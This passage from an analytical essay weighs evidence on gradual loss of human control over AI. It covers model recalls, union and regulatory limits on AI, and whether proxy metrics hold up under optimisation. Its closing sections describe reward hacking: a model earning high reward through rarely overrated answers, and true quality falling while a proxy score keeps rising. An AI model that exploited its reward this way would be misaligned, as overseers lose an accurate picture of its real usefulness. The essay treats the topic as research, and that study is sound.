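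Nobody had said beforehand what kind of jailbreak should lead to a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. An agreed threshold would let observers judge whether the next recall was justified and notice when a recall should have happened but did not.

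The June withdrawal may also affect whether the next one works. A manager at the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that can disappear from the market. Customers who respond by signing up with a second supplier will cope more easily with another withdrawal, but a developer will not be able to cut off those who run models on their own computers. The June withdrawal worked because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, never left the servers under Anthropic's control.

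### Jobs restored at an Australian bank

While OpenAI and Anthropic replaced one AI model with another, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to replace people with AI. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs and a new AI voice bot would take over 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot triaged customer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the union disputed this and took the matter to the workplace tribunal, People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports.

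In August the bank announced that the 45 jobs would stay. It said in a statement that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (The Nightly, *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). The bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

The bank reversed the job cuts, which is different from withdrawing the bot. This still matters for the third claim, because a later reversal depends on having experienced people. But the cuts were easy to undo. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, puts the review at three weeks, so the staff had not had time to scatter or forget the work, and 45 salaries are a small expense for a large bank even in a competitive market. The test would have been fairer if the bank had stated, before it installed the bot, the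 number of calls below which it would no longer need the staff. Instead, the two sides argued about whether calls were falling at all.

A company that had run its call centre without people for five years would face a much harder choice. If it hired and trained staff again because customers were getting bad advice, and kept them while its rivals stayed automated, that would be strong evidence against the third claim.

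### What a working switch is worth

The April rollback and the June suspension resemble the agency's easy withdrawal of its chatbot in the earlier example, which lowered the probability of the scenario only from 20% to about 17%. The second case adds little to the first because both recalls worked for the same reasons: the company ran the model on servers it controlled and had an older version or model to fall back on. Future recalls will probably also work wherever those conditions hold.

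A harder case would be a serious fault in models that a country's businesses had relied on for years, if every older model had the same fault. If people switched those models off and managed without them for six months, that would be about as strong evidence as the costly hospital withdrawal in the same example, which lowered the 20% to about 5%.

An organisation such as a hospital or bank could test how much it depends on AI without waiting for a fault. It could turn off the AI systems in one department for two weeks each year, with safeguards for urgent work, and record how much the staff got done and how many mistakes they made. The staff would have to work without any AI, since switching to another supplier's model would test only the backup. If the department lost 5% of its output in the first year and 40% in the sixth, its managers would know that turning the AI off was becoming too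 disruptive, even though they still could.

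## Restrictions won by unions, cities and regulators

Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss makes the next one more likely. For example, people who lose economic power find it harder to influence the government, which then has less reason to protect the economic power they have left. Jedlička objects that all the feedback in these accounts makes things worse. Neither account includes much of the opposite kind, in which harm provokes people into stopping its cause.

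Such resistance starts with what people believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. Whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whom the public blames for them. Movements then turn the blame into demands. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

Jedlička admits that these revolts often had little lasting effect and that today's protests are too small to halt AI. But many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could also form a bloc against those it has displaced, and the conflict could turn violent. Resistance might therefore make a gradual loss of human power less likely but increase the risk of some other disaster.

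Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Using the state to restrain those companies shifts the burden onto a government that is itself under pressure to replace people. For example, a government that protects its citizens from AI-made propaganda also gains power over what they see and hear. Giving citizens more power over the government would help limit that power, but it would leave the government more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

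The reply works well against income support, which leaves people dependent on the government that pays them, but less well against rules that keep people in their jobs. If a contract requires a port to employ crane operators, the operators still earn wages and the port still needs them. However, the union can enforce the contract only because the port needs its members, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once AI can do the work. The important question is therefore whether restrictions last after the groups that won them lose their leverage.

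A collective restriction is a limit on AI use that a group wins through a contract, a vote, a law or a regulator's order. Companies may ignore the restriction, or obey it only until their competitors start to gain an advantage by ignoring it. The fourth of the five claims is that resistance fails under competition, so a restriction counts strongly against that claim only if people keep and obey it after competitors start to gain that advantage.

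### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. The contract that ended the strike included rules on AI. Members ratified it that October with 99% in favour, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and it ran until 1 May 2026.

WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023) sets out the rules in Article 72. Under that article, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer." Text produced by generative AI therefore does not count as "literary material," the contract's term for writers' work.

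Suppose a studio uses a chatbot to draft a screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. Without Article 72, the studio might pay only the fee for a rewrite. Under the article, it must tell the writer that the draft came from AI and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement that writers get when they start with no assigned material. The chatbot's draft also cannot reduce the writer's credit.

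There are several exceptions:

- The rules do not apply to AI text that someone has already published or exploited, though studios promised not to publish text just to get around them.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, and the result then counts as their own work.
- A studio cannot make a writer use a program that writes scripts, but it can require one that checks for plagiarism.
- The article leaves open whether companies may train AI on writers' work. Both sides reserved their rights.

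Article 72 does not stop a studio from generating scripts with AI or oblige it to hire a writer. The studio gives up the chance to pay less to the writers it does hire, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI scripts. Studios also had their own reasons to be careful with AI, and the article lets them reject any use of it that might endanger a work's copyright.

In April 2026, WGA members approved a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGAE, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). It runs to 1 May 2030 and, according to a WGA summary (2026), keeps all the AI protections from 2023.

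The new contract adds one requirement, set out in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026). A studio must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to another company to train a commercial AI system that can create new material. It need not give notice if the licence is free, the other company is an affiliate, or the public will not have access to the system. The union can ask to discuss a licence, including "remuneration, if any," but this does not entitle writers to a share of the money.

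The renewal is some evidence that the restriction can last. AI models had improved enormously since 2023, and the union was not in a strong position. Its industry was shrinking, and its health fund needed at least $321 million in additional contributions over the life of the contract. If studios had badly wanted to remove Article 72, 2026 would have been a good time to try. But perhaps they didn't mind keeping it because it cost them little.

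It is also hard to tell how well studios have complied. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member guide, promises strong enforcement and asks writers who encounter AI at work to contact the union. It lists the union's court briefs, letters and endorsements of bills, but not how many writers have complained about a studio or won. A writer may be unable to tell that a draft came from a chatbot unless the studio admits it.

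Actors and directors also negotiated new contracts in 2026. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm for employers, describes the results. Producers must bargain with the actors' union before they give a synthetic performer a role that a human would otherwise have played. Directors got more authority over AI-generated footage and a training programme paid for by employers. These terms are mostly about notice, consent and pay, so studios can keep using AI if they follow the procedure. If the fourth claim is right, restrictions like these should last the longest, because competitors gain little by ignoring them.

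### Politico breaks its contract

The union at the news organisation Politico proved that management had broken the AI rules in their contract. The contract, ratified in 2024, requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also requires humans to oversee any AI used in newsgathering.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found two violations. Politico put AI-written summaries on its homepage without human editing during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also gave subscribers a tool that generated 500-word reports, which cited its journalists' articles and contained "glaring errors." Nobody edited those reports either, and Politico had not given the union the required notice in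 either case.

The ruling shows that employees can catch a violation and win. However, the union announced its victory in December 2025, more than a year after the convention, when the summaries had already served their purpose. The union did not mention any penalty in its announcement.

The arbitrator wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed at the expense of accuracy and accountability. News organisations compete on speed, so Politico was under some of the pressure that the fourth claim describes. The arbitrator also found that the tools could not yet match people's accuracy. The accuracy argument will weaken as AI improves, but Politico would still have to give notice and bargain.

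### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have won outright bans. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike for three days in autumn 2024 and then agreed a contract that lasts until 30 September 2030. It covers about 35 ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The text, published by USMX, the alliance that represents the employers, contains three prohibitions:

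- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction."
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that load and unload ships.
- They may not use automation, AI or quantum computing to perform clerical work. Clerks must visually check every truck movement through the gate as it happens, not from a recording.

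The first ban covers only fully automated machines, so it doesn't apply to a machine that needs a little human interaction. The contract is stricter about what the human does for the cranes that stack containers in the yard. Employers may operate new cranes remotely, but a union member must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo. There must be at least one operator per crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

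Employers who want to introduce other new technology must notify the union and negotiate. If there is no local agreement after 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can delay the technology and bargain over staffing, but it cannot block all new technology indefinitely.

The union can also demand an audit of new technology by an outside auditor whom both sides choose. An operator in violation must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' pay. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work.

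Violating the contract for a year would cost $3.65 million. If a fully automated terminal saved its owner $20 million a year (an illustrative figure), the owner could pay the penalty and still keep more than $16 million. A strike is a more serious threat, but it works only while ports need dockworkers, so the union has good reason to stop full automation before it happens.

FreightWaves reported that the union had already won a ban on full automation in the contract that began in 2018, which defined "fully automated" the same way. If the ban holds until the current contract expires, it will have lasted twelve years.

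But the union also made concessions. It had said it would not accept even semi-automation. According to Fortune (2025), the new contract gives ports more freedom to introduce technology, as long as they hire new workers when they do.

Political support may have helped the union. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, met its leaders and came out strongly against port automation. This counts a little against the shifted-burden reply, because a politician sided with workers even though employers said they needed automation to compete. It also illustrates the reply, since a union that needs a president's support may lose it when the president changes.

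The American West Coast is a better comparison for eastern ports than Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, the more automated ports that port operators complain America is falling behind. A company importing furniture to New Jersey can't have it unloaded in Rotterdam instead. West Coast dockworkers have a different union, which had already made allowances for automated terminals and, S&P Global reports, later negotiated over how many mechanics those terminals would employ. If importers switched to western ports because automation had made them cheaper, the eastern ban would have protected some jobs while more of the country's cargo went through automated terminals.

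The dockworkers' ban is better evidence against the fourth claim than the writers' rules are. It prohibits something that employers say they need, it has penalties, and both sides have renewed it. How much it counts depends on how much money employers are losing because of the ban and how much cargo has gone elsewhere, neither of which can be learned from the contract.

### Facial recognition bans

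In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Many of the Data Justice Lab's pre-emptive cases are bans like this one, but some governments soon relaxed theirs.

| Place | Original restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019: no use by city agencies | 2019: staff may have phones that can unlock by recognising a face. 2024: police may try new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval |
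| New Orleans | 2020: no use by police | 2022: police may use it to investigate violent crimes |
| Virginia | 2021: local police may not use it unless the legislature specifically allows it | 2022: allowed for listed purposes, using software at least 98% accurate in federal tests |

Even the original San Francisco ban did not cover private businesses, or federal agencies at the airport. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the police had also got around the ban at least five times by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches, though none produced a match.

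The same newspaper reported in 2025 that police in New Orleans had received alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by. The city's 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. In both cities, police got help from organisations that the restriction did not bind.

New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their bans within two years because police wanted the technology to solve crimes and politicians came to agree with them. Neither government was losing business to a rival city, but the changes still fit Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people will try harder to get around a limit the more value it sacrifices. However, both governments kept some control by replacing the ban with a narrower restriction. Other cities, including Boston, passed bans too, so these three cases do not show how long such bans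 usually last.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that nearly all the votes went against the industry. Companies built more AI infrastructure, and people living near it organised to stop them. This looks like the feedback that Jedlička says is missing from the scenarios.

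The votes are too recent to have an enforcement record, and they are weak evidence about control over AI. Many opponents worried about electricity bills and water and air pollution. A town that keeps out a data centre does not limit what anyone can do with AI, even in that town, because a developer can build in the next county and serve the same customers. The votes would matter more if companies ended up with much less computing capacity than they had planned, rather than similar capacity in different places.

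### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data used to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. It restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check, more information about privacy and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

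OpenAI obeyed the order, but some users got around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

Italy's suspension ended within weeks, after the company changed its product. The American order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026 ended in a similar way. A regulator that gets what it asked for has exercised real power, but neither case showed whether that power would last through years of competition.

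### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and regulates others. Article 5 contains the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025 and have no expiry date. They cover, among other things:

- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
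- building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

Article 5 also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Police may still use it to look for victims of abduction, to prevent an imminent attack or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. None of the Act applies to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

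Companies that violate the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a company cannot win European customers by basing itself somewhere more permissive. This removes much of the advantage that rule-breakers would gain under the fourth claim, at least within Europe. But fines have been possible only since August 2025, so the enforcement record is short. The bans were also fairly easy to adopt, because few large companies relied on the prohibited practices.

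The rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, affect many more businesses. Among other duties, developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce costs for business.

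Someone who believes the fourth claim could have predicted that the prohibitions that cost companies little would start on time and that the Commission would try to postpone the duties that cost them more. The proposal is only mild evidence for the claim, because governments often delay complicated rules that nobody is ready to follow. Another delay would be stronger evidence if the standards were finished and the EU delayed the rules because American or Chinese companies were getting ahead.

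Jedlička expects the EU, the United States and China to keep treating AI differently because their institutions differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that eventually becomes global. If Jedlička is right, researchers could compare regions to see whether one with strict rules keeps them, and whether its companies lose ground to competitors in places without such rules.

### Testing the fourth claim in 2030

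The strongest evidence against the fourth claim would be a restriction that is costly, is enforced, gets renewed and does not just move the activity elsewhere. None of the cases so far clearly meets all four conditions, but the dockworkers' ban might. Their contract expires on 30 September 2030, five months after the writers' contract. Researchers could start collecting the evidence now.

Researchers would first need to know what the automation ban costs, which they could estimate by comparing the cost of moving a container at a terminal covered by the ban with the cost at a similar automated terminal. If automation saves nothing, employers have no reason to break the ban, and its survival is very little evidence about competition.

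The union and the employers could make enforcement easier to judge by publishing the number of audits, what the auditors found and how long each violation lasted. A record with no violations would be weak evidence of compliance if nobody had asked for an audit.

Displacement is harder to measure because ports can lose market share while still growing. Suppose the ports covered by the ban and their automated rivals each handle 10 million containers a year. Five years later, the covered ports handle 9 million and the rivals handle 13 million. If the covered ports had kept their half of the market, they would be handling 11 million, so about 2 million containers, or 18% of that total, have moved. Some may have moved for other reasons, such as tariffs or a drought in the Panama Canal, and researchers would have to allow for these before attributing the shift to the ban.

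Suppose the two sides renew the ban in 2030 without weakening it, and do so again when the next contract expires. Suppose also that throughout this time automated terminals are clearly cheaper, auditors catch violations and employers correct them, and the ban diverts little cargo. For illustration, assume this outcome has a probability of 0.1 if a gradual loss-of-control scenario is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which lowers a 20% probability for the scenario to about 6%.

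If this does not happen, the probability rises only to about 27%. People fully in control might still choose to end the ban because they want cheaper shipping, or because dockworkers accept generous compensation for their jobs. It would be more worrying if most people wanted to keep a restriction and their governments and unions could not make companies obey it.

A renewal of the ban in 2030 would be especially informative if AI and robots could do most dock work by then. Employers would need dockworkers much less, so the union would have kept the ban after losing much of the leverage that won it.

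## Metrics that kept tracking what people wanted

The first of the five claims is that measurable targets stop tracking what they are meant to measure when AI systems optimize hard for them. This claim would be less believable if people had often optimized hard for such targets for years and the thing they cared about had kept improving too.

Testing whether a metric still tracks what people wanted requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of the real goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. For example, if a school's funding depends on its pupils' marks in a reading test, researchers could give some of the pupils a different test that the school has never seen. A counterexample to the first claim needs strong pressure to improve the proxy and gains in both measures. A comparison group of schools under less pressure also helps, because the pupils' reading might have improved anyway.

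Evidence that a metric kept tracking what people wanted has to come from after people began pursuing the metric. For example, children who grow up with many books at home tend to read well. If a government sent every family a hundred books, the number of books per home would rise, but many of them would go unread.

### When selecting on a proxy still helps

The simplest model treats a proxy as a sum:

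proxy = real goal + error

Suppose a city ranks tutoring programmes by their pupils' test scores. The programmes' true benefits and the errors in their scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, half of any programme's lead is then real. A programme that scores 30 points above average is about 15 points better, and one that scores 40 points above is about 20 points better. The gap between score and benefit has grown from 15 points to 20, which is Goodhart drift, but the city still gains by choosing the higher score. A widening gap is therefore compatible with people getting more of what they want. Continued improvement in the real goal counts against the first claim, even if the proxy rises faster.

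Now suppose that one programme in 1,000 leaks the test answers, which adds 100 points to its score regardless of its quality. Programmes that score more than 30 points above average are still about 17 points better than average, since few of them leaked the answers. Nearly all those that score more than 80 points above average did leak them, and as a group they are only about 1 point better than average. A city therefore does well to choose from programmes above the 30-point cutoff, but raising the cutoff to 80 makes its choice little better than picking at random.

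*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for language models. It considers a model that is rewarded for its answers and penalised for departing from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are independent of the real goal and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are vanishingly rare, then relaxing the penalty can raise the real goal without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors occasionally occur, a model can earn an enormous average reward while being no more useful than it was at the start. It can do this by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward system vastly overrates. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that this is the usual outcome of training, only that it is possible.

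Kwa and colleagues also tested some real reward systems. One scored 16,000 chatbot texts, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A deliberate search for overrated texts found little that a model could exploit. The errors therefore looked light-tailed, although they warn that future reward systems may differ. They also think that the error and the benefit are not independent in practice. In the tutoring example, if tutors spent half their time drilling pupils on old test papers, that decision would raise the error and lower the benefit.

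### Blood pressure and irregular heartbeats

High blood pressure predicts strokes, and frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death. Doctors had drugs that reduced both. Both measures looked like good proxies for whether a drug helped patients, but randomised trials showed that only blood pressure was.

The SHEP Cooperative Research Group gave either drugs or a placebo to 4,736 people aged 60 and over whose systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was at least 160. According to its report, *Prevention of stroke by antihypertensive drug treatment in older persons* (1991), systolic pressure over five years averaged 143 in the treated group and 155 in the placebo group. Strokes occurred in 5.2 of every 100 people in the treated group and 8.2 of every 100 in the placebo group, a reduction of 36%.

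In trials of blood pressure drugs, the benefit grew in proportion to the reduction in pressure. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 trials with 344,716 participants. Each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut major events such as strokes and heart attacks by about 10%, and strokes alone by 13%. People who started with normal pressure benefited about as much in relative terms. Adler and colleagues found no reliable sign of a level at which treatment stopped working, although some earlier studies had suggested that very low pressure might be harmful.

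Blood pressure is still an imperfect proxy. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, used 18 trials to estimate that a new trial would have to lower systolic pressure by 7.1 points before one could confidently predict fewer strokes. They found no such threshold for deaths from all causes. *Association Between Magnitude of Differential Blood Pressure Reduction and Secondary Stroke Prevention* reports that most single trials in people who had already had a stroke also failed to show a significant reduction in further strokes, perhaps because the trials were small and lowered pressure only a little. Blood pressure is therefore a more reliable proxy for someone who wants to avoid a stroke than for someone who wants to live longer.

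The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the other proxy. It enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack and whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so treatment worked by the measure doctors were watching. Journal Watch reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

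Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, describe a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows the electrical signals that make the heart beat, and in heart muscle that is short of blood, slow signals can loop back and set off a dangerous rhythm. If so, the error in the proxy was far from independent of the goal, since the drug suppressed extra beats and killed patients through the same action. Karakasis and colleagues accept the result but argue that doctors have applied it too widely. Nearly four in five of the patients had had their heart attack within the previous 30 days, and flecainide may be safe for some people with other kinds of heart disease, though the evidence for this is mostly observational. Whether a proxy works in one group of people may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works in another.

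The blood pressure trials show that a proxy can keep tracking a goal under heavy optimisation when it lies on the causal path to that goal. They are weaker evidence about proxies that people have reason to falsify, because nobody in these trials stood to gain from a false reading.

### Test scores and adult earnings

Teachers and schools often stand to gain from misleading test scores. The best-known evidence that the scores measure something worthwhile is *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013). The study linked the school records of about a million children in a large American city to tax records. It estimated each teacher's "value-added", which is how much the teacher raised pupils' test scores beyond what their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. Having a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added for one year raised college attendance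 at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from a base of 37%, and earnings at age 28 by 1.3%.

Better teachers might get pupils who were going to do well anyway, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at what happened when a good teacher left a school and the next year's pupils had someone else. The effect on college attendance was almost the same, 0.86 points, but the estimate for earnings was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

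Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Comment*, reproduced the findings with data from North Carolina but disputed their meaning. When teachers moved, their pupils' preparation tended to change too, which confounded the comparison. Rothstein estimated a moderate bias in value-added scores and concluded that the results on adult outcomes were too sensitive to statistical choices to support strong conclusions. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected these criticisms in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Reply to Rothstein*.

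Even if Chetty and colleagues are right on every point, their findings are not a counterexample to the first claim. The district put little pressure on teachers to raise their value-added scores, so the study used adult earnings as a held-out check on a proxy that hardly anyone was trying to raise. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that teachers might cheat or teach to the test if their jobs depended on these scores, and suggest repeating the study in a district that uses value-added to judge teachers.

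High schools in Texas in the 1990s come closer to a real test. The state rated each school by the share of its tenth-graders who passed exams in maths, reading and writing, and it counted the worst result among several groups of pupils. Newspapers printed the ratings, and a school with the lowest one risked layoffs or closure. The pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating rose from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, so a school's risk of receiving it could change from year to year. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues compared year groups in the same school that faced different levels of this risk in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, and followed the pupils to the age of 25.

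Pupils were more likely to pass maths and to attend a four-year college when their school was in danger of the lowest rating. The gains went mostly to pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade. The increase in earnings was statistically significant for that group but not for all pupils together, at least in the main analysis.

However, the same exams did harm at schools that were safe from the lowest rating and were trying to reach the second-highest, "Recognized". The table shows the estimated effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

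| | School in danger of the lowest rating | School close to the second-highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths | +4.7 points | no clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Deming and colleagues explain the contrast by what each school had to do to change its rating. Schools in danger had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% of them had passed maths in eighth grade. These schools had too many weak pupils for any trick to fix their results, so they had to teach better. Schools near the Recognized rating had year groups of about 114, and 84% had passed. Moving a few weak pupils into special education, where the state did not count them, could be enough to earn the rating. Weak pupils there were 2.4 percentage points more likely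 to enter special education for the first time, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2%. Once Deming and colleagues took this into account, the harm to weak pupils disappeared from their estimates.

This is the best evidence from schools against the first claim, because schools under serious pressure raised a proxy, and years later a measure they were not judged on rose too. It applies only to schools where teaching was the easiest way to improve the number. It also compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it does not show whether Texas was better off with the ratings than without them.

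### Cheating in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' answers, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standard test from 1993 to 2000. A cheating teacher's class should make a large gain one year and lose it the next, and its answer sheets should look odd. For example, many pupils might give the same answers to a block of questions, or get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. These two signs were almost unrelated in most classrooms, but the share of classes with large temporary gains rose sharply among those with the strangest answers. From that excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

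In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back failing pupils in some grades. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many weak pupils, but not in the others.

The city later asked the two researchers to help choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes how special staff gave about 120 classrooms a different version of the test, three or four weeks after the original, and kept the answer sheets under close guard. Scores fell sharply in classrooms the researchers had suspected of cheating. Classrooms with equally large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept almost all of their gains. The city opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

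The retest was a good held-out measure of whether pupils could really answer the questions, but a held-out measure cannot detect drift that affects it too. Pupils who had spent the year practising for that kind of test would do well on both versions, even if being able to answer the questions was not worth much. Researchers have often found large gains on high-stakes tests and much smaller gains, or none, on other tests of similar material.

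Most Chicago classrooms did not cheat, even under pressure. The city's school system had been retesting about 100 classrooms a year for some time before 2002, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade of it disciplining anyone for cheating on this test. The retests, a held-out measure, did little to deter cheating when the school system rarely acted on the results.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

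In the early 2000s the British government set targets for how long patients in England could wait for treatment, published hospitals' ratings and threatened to fire managers who missed the targets. Scotland did not adopt the same regime, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the two countries in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010). They also compared English hospitals that were under more and less pressure. They found that the targets reduced waiting, and saw no sign that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely watched care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

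Bevan and Hood describe worse outcomes from the same period in *What's measured is what matters* (2006). Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under the limit. Some patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments because the hospital's four-hour clock started only when they came in. An eye hospital in Bristol had a target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. Staff cancelled and delayed follow-ups, and about 25 patients lost some of their sight.

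Both accounts can be right, because Propper and colleagues measured effects across many hospitals, where a disaster in one eye clinic would barely register. Their result is evidence that heavy pressure need not spoil a metric overall, but the Bristol cases show that a good average can hide harm to particular patients. Waiting time was also an unusually good target because patients dislike waiting itself. Much of what the metric measured was therefore part of the real goal, which left less room for the metric and the goal to diverge.

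### National income and life satisfaction

Governments have pursued economic growth for decades, but most gain little from raising reported life satisfaction, so it could serve as a held-out measure for national income. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become much happier as the country grew richer. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to argue that happiness does rise with economic growth. Easterlin and others maintain that the link disappears over long periods.

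The dispute depends partly on survey errors, and it is a poor test of the first claim whichever side is right. If Easterlin is right, people tried hard to raise incomes and satisfaction stayed about the same. That is disappointing, but it is not the decline that the welfare-loss version describes.

### Reward models and ratings

Unlike schools and hospitals, AI developers can optimize a proxy as hard as they like in an experiment and observe the results. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for those preferences.

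The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao and colleagues, published in 2022. It would have been expensive to ask people about every answer, so the researchers let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for them. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the optimisation continued. For one common kind of training, the curve has the form

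gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and the data it learned from. With α = 2 and β = 1, for illustration, the gold score peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero by 7.4. The proxy score gives no warning of either point, because it keeps going up.

That result is several years old, and the systems were small by today's standards. Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits this method, with GPT-4's judgement of the answers as the held-out measure.

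Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They used 1,000 prompts from real users, with 600 answers to each, and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The improvement in the gold score was roughly proportional to

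√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far training may move the model. While K is smaller than log M, pushing harder helps. Beyond that it brings no further gain and may start to do damage. More comparisons raise the ceiling, but slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the largest possible improvement by only about 35%.

In these experiments, optimising a proxy improves the real goal, or at least the gold model's version of it, up to a peak. Developers who know roughly where the peak is can stop before it. They need a held-out measure to find it, because the proxy keeps rising past the peak, and they need to be willing to stop while the proxy is still rising.

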